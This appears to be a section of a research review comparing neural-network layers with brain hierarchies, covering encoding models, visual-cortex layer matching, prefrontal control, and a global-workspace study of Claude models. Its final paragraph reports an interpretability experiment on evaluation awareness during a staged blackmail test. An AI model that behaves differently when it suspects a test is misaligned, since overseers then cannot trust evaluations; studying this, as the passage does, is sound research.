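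Applied to the last result, the reasoning that supports next-word prediction would suggest that the brain understands English by translating it into German, although none of the five participants spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth propose that good features help with all of these tasks because they contain many kinds of linguistic information. They argue that this evidence can't show that the brain predicts words, but they don't claim that the brain doesn't.

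Another argument that the brain predicts upcoming words is that activity before a word begins carries information about that word. A commentary by Antonello (2026), *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, discusses new evidence that the statistics of language could explain this finding. Neighbouring words are related, so a response to the current word will also correlate with the next one.

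Flexible regressions can also favour the wrong model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* generated artificial responses from each of 20 vision models in turn and fitted all 20 models to them. The model that had generated the responses did not always fit them best.

### The middle-layer peak as a test case

In *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) tested five language models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. They gave the models between 1 and 640 words of context. In every model, middle layers predicted brain activity better than early or late ones whenever the context was longer than one word. The middle layers' predictions also kept improving as the context grew.

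To explain why middle layers predict brain activity best, Proietti and colleagues partitioned the variance explained by activations from 5-word and 640-word contexts. Middle layers had the largest share unique to the long context, and late layers had the largest share unique to the short one. Proietti and colleagues suggest that middle layers predict best because they balance recent words with wider context.

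Random splits can't explain this peak, because the researchers held out consecutive quarters of the chapter and dropped five scans at each boundary. A 640-word context for the test text can still include training text, which might slightly inflate the scores for long contexts, but the peak also appeared with short ones.

Word position is harder to exclude because the study describes no control for it, but the results from untrained GPT-2 XL are evidence against it. That model's predictions came almost entirely from position and length, yet its best layer was among the first six in 19 of 20 runs. Position would therefore explain a peak in the middle layers only if training made position easier to decode from them.

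The most serious alternative explanation is that middle layers have richer features in general. Antonello and Huth found that layers 60–80% of the way up two GPT-2 models predicted brain activity best, and that intermediate layers were also best at predicting other sets of features. In the smaller model, the last of the 12 layers explained nothing that layer 9 didn't, although it predicted the next word better. Skean and colleagues' results on text classification and ranking also fit this explanation. The balance between short and long context may be one reason the features are rich, but the partitioning doesn't show that this balance causes the peak.

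All layers of a standard transformer have vectors of the same length, so the middle layers don't predict brain activity better because they supply more features. Their activations might, however, use more independent directions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested a version of this idea on 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They estimated how many dimensions the activations of a 12-layer BERT model effectively occupied. This number peaked at layer 10 and didn't follow the brain scores. The model's surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is under the model, didn't follow them either.

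The differences between layers were also small in that study. Most pairs of layers didn't differ significantly in most brain regions. Fixed word vectors from another model predicted activity slightly better on average than BERT did, but BERT's input was only the current sentence, about 15 words, so the study could have missed an advantage that depends on long contexts. The peak in Proietti's models is probably real, but it gives no reason to look for goals in the middle layers.

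### Replies to the critics

Reviewing an earlier draft by Hadidi's group in *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase agreed that random splits had undermined the results in question but objected to extending the criticism to the whole field. A spot check suggested that most published studies had kept neighbouring data together, and many had controlled for word rate since 2016. The three disputed datasets were also small, with ten, five and five participants. Other studies had found the link between predicting the next word and predicting brain activity in scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95.

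In the published version, Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets and report that only one of 28 studies on other data used random splits. They also acknowledge that their choice of voxels may favour simple features, a possibility Nastase had raised. The larger studies make it likely that the link is real in natural stories, but they don't resolve the objection from Antonello and Huth, who also found the link but dispute what it means.

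Other defenders address the worry that large models fit brain data only because they are so flexible. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and brains persisted after dimensionality reduction. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, replaced a layer's activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Their autoencoder ordered its features from general to specific, and the general ones predicted brain activity best. This makes it less likely that the predictions rely on quirks of the model, and it is consistent with Antonello and Huth's explanation. However, two of the features that often predicted voxels mainly tracked the number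 of tokens in a sentence.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter tests. Among other requirements, models had to predict brain activity better than random features with the same number of dimensions or the same slow fluctuations. No model passed. But the models' predictions correlated positively with brain activity in only 35 of 414 comparisons, so they mostly failed before the strict controls mattered. In one dataset, even one person's brain activity failed the test when used in place of the model. The result may therefore reflect the data and methods as much as the models.

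*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) gives the defenders evidence from an intervention rather than a correlation. It trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well, and their performance on tests of syntax and meaning dropped. The study concludes that models need brain alignment to be linguistically competent. But if brain prediction depends on general linguistic features, the training could have reduced both brain prediction and test performance by removing those features, even if the model and the brain share no computation.

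### What encoding and decoding say about causes

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) argues that the causal interpretation of a result depends on the experiment as well as the type of model. The key difference between experiments is whether the researcher sets the variable as a stimulus or records it as a response.

If a researcher assigns goals to prompts at random and the goal helps predict a unit's activity, the instruction must affect that unit, directly or through other units. The same regression shows less when the variable is the model's own choice, because the unit may influence the choice or the prompt may influence both. Neither regression shows that changing the unit would change what the model does.

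A decoder's weights are harder to interpret than an encoding model's. Suppose a set of prompts crosses two goals (g = +1 or −1) with two formats (f = +1 or −1), and one unit's activity is g + f while another's is f. A linear decoder recovers the goal perfectly by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second unit's weight is as large as the first's, although the goal has no effect on that unit, because the decoder uses it to cancel out the format. An encoding model gives the goal a weight of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second.

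The difference between encoding and decoding weights matters for steering. Adding the encoding weights (1, 0) to the two units raises the goal signal without changing the format signal. Adding the difference between the average activations for the two goals does the same. Adding the decoder's weights (1, −1) also lowers the second unit, which may affect later layers as a change of format would. Researchers who steer with a probe's weights could therefore change the model's behaviour partly through a variable they meant to control for.

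## Disputes over hierarchy in the brain

A depth profile can easily be read as a hierarchy, with simple features in the early layers and abstract ones, perhaps including goals, in the later layers. Much of the support for this reading comes from vision research, where the layers of image networks seemed to match the areas of visual cortex in order. Neuroscientists now disagree about what that match shows. They also disagree about which part of the frontal lobe is at the top of the system that controls behaviour, a question more closely related to the search for goals in a model.

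### The match between layers and visual areas

Visual information enters the cortex at V1, an area at the back of the brain. One major route, the ventral stream, continues through V2, V3 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to objects. *STSBench* (2026), which introduces a dataset of recordings from primate visual cortex, summarises early comparisons of this stream with artificial neural networks. Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the activity of IT neurons well. Later studies found that the order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas, with early layers best at predicting V1 and later layers best at predicting V4 and IT. In 2015, Güçlü and van Gerven described a gradient in the complexity of what these areas represent.

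*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) used representational similarity analysis to find which regions of the human brain matched each of a network's eight layers. Low layers matched only the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and high layers matched regions farther forward. The same order appeared in the dorsal stream, a second visual pathway that largely processes movement and space. The network was trained only to name objects, so the match may reflect something more general than the steps of object recognition.

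### Replacing a layer with brain activity

These studies measured how well activity in one system predicts or resembles activity in another. Sexton and Love (2022) argue in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* for a stricter test, in which a layer and a brain area correspond only if the area's activity can perform the layer's function.

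They used VGG-16, a network trained on about a million photographs to name objects. For each pair of brain area and layer, they fitted a linear mapping from brain activity to the layer's activations, using images for which they had both. They then did activation patching with the brain as the source, using the mapping to translate brain activity from new images and inserting the result in place of the layer's own activations. If the layers above named the object correctly, the translated brain activity had worked as a substitute for those activations.

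In two sets of human brain scans, activity from every visual area, even V1, worked best when it was fed into a late layer. The same was true of V4 and IT in recordings from monkeys. But when Sexton and Love analysed the monkey recordings with an ordinary prediction method, they found the familiar order, in which early areas match early layers and late areas match late layers.

They explain the conflict by proposing that IT sends information about objects back to earlier areas. Most activity in an early area would still concern local detail, which dominates ordinary measures, but a small part would carry the object's category. To test this, they divided the monkey recordings into 10-millisecond steps and asked whether one area's past signal helped predict the other's future signal. For raw firing rates, prediction from V4 to IT appeared first, whereas for the ability to drive VGG-16, prediction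 from IT to V4 appeared first and the influence later ran both ways.

One objection is that late layers are easier to replace with brain data. Replacing an early layer takes fine detail about every part of an image, which a brain scan can't supply, whereas replacing a late layer takes little more than the category. Sexton and Love reply that nobody should claim a correspondence from data too poor to support it. They also found that VGG-16 tends to remove added noise as processing continues, so errors in an early layer need not grow. The reply is fair, but poor data also can't show that V1 doesn't match early layers.

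Their experiment also intervenes on the network rather than the brain. The upper layers of VGG-16 act as a decoder, and a decoder can use information in a brain area that the regions it projects to do not use. Standard decoders trained directly on the scans did no better than chance, so much of the success came from what VGG-16 had already learned about images. The results are good evidence that V1 contains some information related to object category, but weaker evidence that V1 works like a late layer.

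### Accurate predictions without a ladder

St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, distinguish three claims that people make when they call V1 to V4 a hierarchy:

- Later areas need more processing steps than earlier ones (a compositional hierarchy).
- Later areas build on the representations in earlier ones (an entailment hierarchy).
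- Neurons in later areas respond to larger parts of the image (an integration hierarchy).

A system can satisfy any one of these without the others. To find out which are needed for accurate prediction, St-Yves and colleagues trained networks to predict brain activity directly, using scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 scenes. One network had a single stack of layers for all four areas. Another had a separate stack for each area, trained independently, so the stack for V4 could not use anything learned for V1.

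The single-stack network predicted brain activity better than AlexNet, an object-recognition network, in about 80% of voxels. It did about as well as the network with separate stacks, but only the single-stack network learned a compositional hierarchy. The share of its accuracy that depended on the bottom half of its layers fell from roughly 60% for V1 to 30% for V4. In the network with separate stacks, that share was about 75% for V1 to V3 and over 90% for V4, so predicting V4 required no more depth than predicting V1.

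To test entailment, they froze the layers trained on one area and fitted a new read-out for another. If V4 builds on V1, layers trained on V4 should also predict V1, while layers trained on V1 should predict V4 poorly. On an index where 1 means strict entailment and 0 means none, AlexNet scored 1.0, the single stack 0.9 and the separate stacks 0.3. In both brain-trained networks, the image region that matters to each area grew from V1 to V4.

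St-Yves and colleagues suggest that a single stack of layers forces these properties to go together. Units in deeper layers of an image network receive input from a larger part of the image, so deep layers will tend to be the best match for any brain area that responds to large regions. The order of the best-matching layers could then come from the size of those regions, even if the brain areas don't process information in that order. Transformers don't have this constraint, because attention can reach the whole preceding text from the first layer. But information from a long prompt may still take several layers to reach the token that a researcher probes, which can produce a similar order.

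The experiment shows that a network can predict brain activity accurately without a hierarchy, but the brain may still have one. St-Yves and colleagues say that their separate stacks would be obviously wrong as an account of the brain's wiring. Deleting the V1 stack would leave the V4 stack unchanged, whereas removing V1 from the brain would eliminate the activity in V4. Their networks explained only 37% to 78% of the explainable variance, depending on the person and the area, and the unexplained part might distinguish the hierarchical design from the separate stacks.

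### Better networks in a worse order

In *Brain hierarchy score* (2021), Nonaka, Majima and colleagues measured how closely the order of layers in 29 image networks follows the order of brain areas. They numbered five visual areas from 1 (V1) to 5 (the object-responsive areas beyond V4) and found which area best predicted each unit's activity. The score is the average of two rank correlations, one between each unit's layer number and the number of its best area, and one from the reverse analysis, which finds the best layer for each voxel. Predicting one person's brain activity from other people's gave a score of 0.59, which they treat as an upper limit.

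AlexNet scored 0.42 for how well the order of its layers matched the order of visual areas in the brain, while ResNet-152, a much deeper and more accurate network, scored 0.14. Across all 29 networks, the score fell as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose (a correlation of −0.73). Yet the more accurate networks better predicted activity in V4 (a correlation of 0.76) and in the areas beyond it (0.68). A network can therefore have layers that match each area better but are in the wrong order.

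The result for ResNets matters for transformers because both use skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. A transformer's residual stream depends on these connections. In networks that have them, the brain area that best matched each layer alternated between V1 and V3 as depth increased. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry early features directly to deep layers. However, when they added skip connections to AlexNet, its score fell only slightly.

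High scores were associated more with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. Among the 29 networks, only AlexNet and the VGG family had these as intermediate layers, and they are older and less accurate than most of the others. The negative correlation may therefore result more from a change in network design than from a conflict between recognising objects and resembling the brain. But design does not fully explain the correlation either, since adding two fully connected layers to a ResNet-based network raised its score only from 0.38 to 0.41.

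### The order in newer networks

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) found the expected order in DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn from unlabelled images. They identified the layer that best predicted each brain region and correlated that layer's depth with the region's distance from V1. The correlation was 0.38, so distance accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the best layer's depth. They acknowledge that straight-line distance is a crude substitute for a region's rank in the visual hierarchy.

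The order in time was much clearer. Magnetic recordings of brain activity, which can follow changes within a fraction of a second, showed that early layers made their best predictions soon after the image appeared and deep layers made theirs later. The correlation between depth and time is 0.96 in the main text and 0.84 in a figure caption, but both are far higher than the score for distance. Neighbouring layers don't provide independent evidence, but an order that runs through the whole network is hard to dismiss. The result also shows that skip connections don't necessarily destroy the match.

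A second study helps test whether fitting a regression at every layer would produce an order like this automatically. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) predicted the same brain data from a network's ordinary activations and, separately, from its gradients, then compared the results. Gradients are the error signals that training passes from the last layer back to the first to adjust the weights.

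For activations in a small DINOv3 model, the correlation between a region's distance from V1 and its best layer was 0.35, and shallower layers peaked earlier in time. For gradients, the correlation was −0.27, and all layers peaked at about the same time. The gradients still carried information, because they predicted some brain activity that the activations missed. So the regression does not impose the expected order on every signal it receives, and the same layers can line up with the brain in opposite directions depending on which of their signals a researcher measures.

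All this evidence concerns vision. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared 37 vision and language models with brain scans of people looking at scenes. In the vision models, deeper layers matched regions farther forward in the brain. The language models, which read captions of the scenes, showed no such gradient and mainly matched a region at the side of the brain that responds to people and animals. This match was present at the first layer, then grew and levelled off. Its strength at the first layer almost perfectly predicted its final level (0.97).

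A caption already names what is in the picture, so a language model is given information that the visual system has to work out from the image. The contrast may reflect the inputs more than the models. Even for vision, the results fit two pathways better than a single hierarchy, and areas on the pathway for scene layout matched layers across a wide range of depths. This gives little support for treating a language model's layer number as a position in the brain's hierarchy.

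### The frontal lobe's gradient of abstraction

Rules, plans and goals depend heavily on the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Many neuroscientists think its parts process more abstract information the closer they are to the front. Vogelsang and D'Esposito (2018) describe two versions of this idea in *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops*.

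In a model from Koechlin and colleagues, the back of the frontal cortex selects a movement in response to a stimulus, the middle takes the present context into account, and the front brings in information from earlier events. Badre and D'Esposito focus on rules instead. A simple rule might be to answer the phone in your own office but not in a colleague's. A more abstract rule changes how that one applies, for example if certain colleagues want you to answer their phones when they are away. When people performed four tasks of increasing abstractness in a scanner, activity moved forward from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, to the frontopolar cortex at the front.

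Studies of brain damage fit this order. Badre and colleagues tested 12 patients with frontal lesions, who had a 62% chance of a deficit on any given task. The chance rose to 91% if the patient had a deficit on a less abstract task, but only to 76% if the patient had a deficit on a more abstract one. In another study of 26 patients, premotor damage impaired performance at all three levels of the task, while damage near the front impaired only the highest level.

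Vogelsang and D'Esposito consider this direct evidence of a hierarchy. But more abstract tasks include the simpler ones as steps. If a region performs a simple step, damage to it should disrupt every task that includes the step, even if no region controls any other. The lesions therefore show which tasks depend on which regions, but not where control comes from. Other researchers doubt the gradient itself. Crittenden and Duncan, for instance, propose that areas farther forward become active because the tasks are harder.

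### An apex in the middle

Nee and D'Esposito (2016), in *The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex*, tested the gradient and the direction of control in one experiment. Their 24 participants judged whether each letter followed the previous one in the word "tablet", or whether each position followed the previous one in tracing a star. In some blocks, they had to restart the sequence, which meant switching to a different rule. In others, they had to remember their place during a delay full of distractions. In a third kind of block, they had to do both.

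The gradient appeared as predicted. Selecting the relevant feature engaged the back, switching rules engaged the middle, and remembering a place for later engaged the front. Regions at the back and in the middle distinguished letters from positions, but regions at the front did not. Activity at the back was related to how fast people responded at the time (a correlation of 0.69) but not to how fast they responded when they returned to the original sequence (0.04). Activity at the front was more closely related to speed on returning (0.31) than to speed at the time (0.06). Difficulty can't explain the activity at the front, because the delay task also produced it and was the easiest task.

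Nee and D'Esposito then estimated how strongly the regions influenced each other. They used dynamic causal modelling, which represents the regions with equations, fits different patterns of influence to the scans and compares how well each explains the data. For each region, they calculated

hierarchical strength = average outgoing influence − average incoming influence

The score peaked in the middle and was lowest in the lateral frontopolar cortex, at the front. If the front directs the rest, it should have the highest score. Tracing studies in macaques have also found that the middle has more outgoing connections relative to incoming ones than the areas on either side, though part of the human frontopolar cortex may have no counterpart in monkeys.

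Dynamic causal modelling can only rank the patterns that researchers give it, 99 in this study. The location of the peak also depends somewhat on how regions are labelled. The highest-scoring region, in the middle frontal gyrus, counted as a front region in the analysis of letters and positions but as a middle region later in the same paper. The low score of the frontopolar cortex doesn't depend on that label.

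In the review *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, Chau, Law and colleagues (2025) place the frontopolar cortex at the top of the hierarchy when regions are ranked by abstraction, but the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex at the top when they are ranked by outgoing influence. They suggest that several hierarchies can exist at once. Loops connect cortical regions over short and long distances, so the apparent order may also change with the task.

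The review also describes an experiment in which the most abstract brain region, the frontopolar cortex, did not match the last stage of a network. Law and colleagues trained a network to imitate people's choices between two options, each made up of 20 gambles, and used representational similarity analysis to compare its stages with brain scans. Visual cortex matched the input. The frontopolar cortex matched an intermediate stage that reduced the gambles to a few features, such as their average and spread. The posterior cingulate cortex matched the stage that combined these features to guide the choice.

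### What a layer number could stand for

Researchers who call one brain region "higher" than another may mean that it sits farther along the wiring, becomes active later, represents more abstract information, or controls the other region. A layer's number in a neural network relates differently to each of these meanings.

| Meaning of "higher" | Typical evidence in the brain | What a transformer's layer number indicates |
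|---|---|---|
| Farther along the wiring | Tracing of connections | The largest number of layers the information can have passed through |
| Later in time | Recordings of when activity peaks | The order of computation at one token |
| More abstract | Tasks with increasingly abstract rules | Nothing on its own |
| In control of other parts | Lesions and estimates of influence | Which layers can affect which, but not how strongly |

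A layer's number comes closest to the order of wiring. But layer 20 can directly read what layer 2 wrote to the residual stream, so a result that appears at layer 20 may have taken only a few steps to compute. Layer numbers give the exact order in time for a single token but not for a whole response, because the model runs its first layer on each new token after running its last layer on the previous one.

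Experiments have to establish how abstract the information in a layer is. The orientation of lines is a classic simple feature, associated with V1. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) reports that researchers could decode it from areas throughout the macaque ventral stream, as far as IT, and that units in the top layers of image networks also responded to it. A late layer can therefore contain simple information, just as an intermediate stage of a network can best match the frontopolar cortex.

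Control is where the comparison with the brain is most misleading. Suppose that every layer of a 32-layer transformer influenced every later layer with a strength of 1. Layer l would then send influence to 32 − l layers and receive it from l − 1. Averaged over the 31 other layers, with missing connections counted as zero, its score on a measure like that of Nee and D'Esposito would be

((32 − l) − (l − 1)) / 31 = (33 − 2l) / 31

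A transformer's first layer would score +1 and its last −1, which would put the layer that has barely started to process the text at the top of the hierarchy. The score is informative in the brain because influence can run in both directions. Within a transformer's forward pass, the design allows only earlier layers to affect later ones, and only interventions can show how much one layer affects another. The asymmetry in the lesion studies would be equally uninformative in a transformer, since damage to layer 5 can disrupt layer 25 but never the reverse.

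In the brain, a region that holds a goal could send signals back to areas that process vision, but in a transformer, a goal at layer 30 can't guide layer 10 unless the model first expresses it in text. A goal readable near the top of the network may therefore only record a choice that lower layers have already made. The late preference signal in Gemma 3 may be an example.

### A workspace in place of a ladder

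According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and information becomes available for deliberate reasoning and report when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. This availability doesn't depend on the information's level in a processing hierarchy. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar workspace in Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5.

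The study uses the Jacobian lens, one of the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried on evaluation awareness. At each layer, the lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word. The geometry of these directions fell into three blocks, which the study calls sensory, workspace and motor. With depth rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the readouts were mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they showed abstract concepts that tended to persist from one token to the next. In the last layers, they showed the word the model was about to produce.

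The first band may appear empty only because early layers hold the same concepts in a form that the lens can't read, as the study acknowledges. But a test that doesn't rely on the lens suggests a real change around layer 38. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions and placed the result in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activations shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about layer 38, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. This shows the depth at which the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous word, but it may settle on a goal at a different depth.

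The theory relies on loops to broadcast information in the brain, whereas the model broadcasts it through successive layers and across tokens. Within the workspace band, MLP blocks amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, while in the early layers they amplified both almost equally. Certain attention heads also passed the workspace's contents to later tokens.

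Computation within the band still follows some order. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence, the lens showed words about arithmetic first, then "nine" at later layers and "seven" at even later ones. The steps of a calculation can therefore occur at successive layers, even though many later components can read each result.

If a goal stayed in such a workspace, its depth profile would look more like a plateau than a peak, and choosing a best layer within the workspace would mean little. Some methods could also miss the goal, because the lens directions active at any one time never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. In the study's test of evaluation awareness, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario" at every token, throughout the workspace layers, while the model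 faced a staged opportunity for blackmail. The share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, but because the researchers changed all those layers together, the result does not show whether changing any one of them would have been enough.
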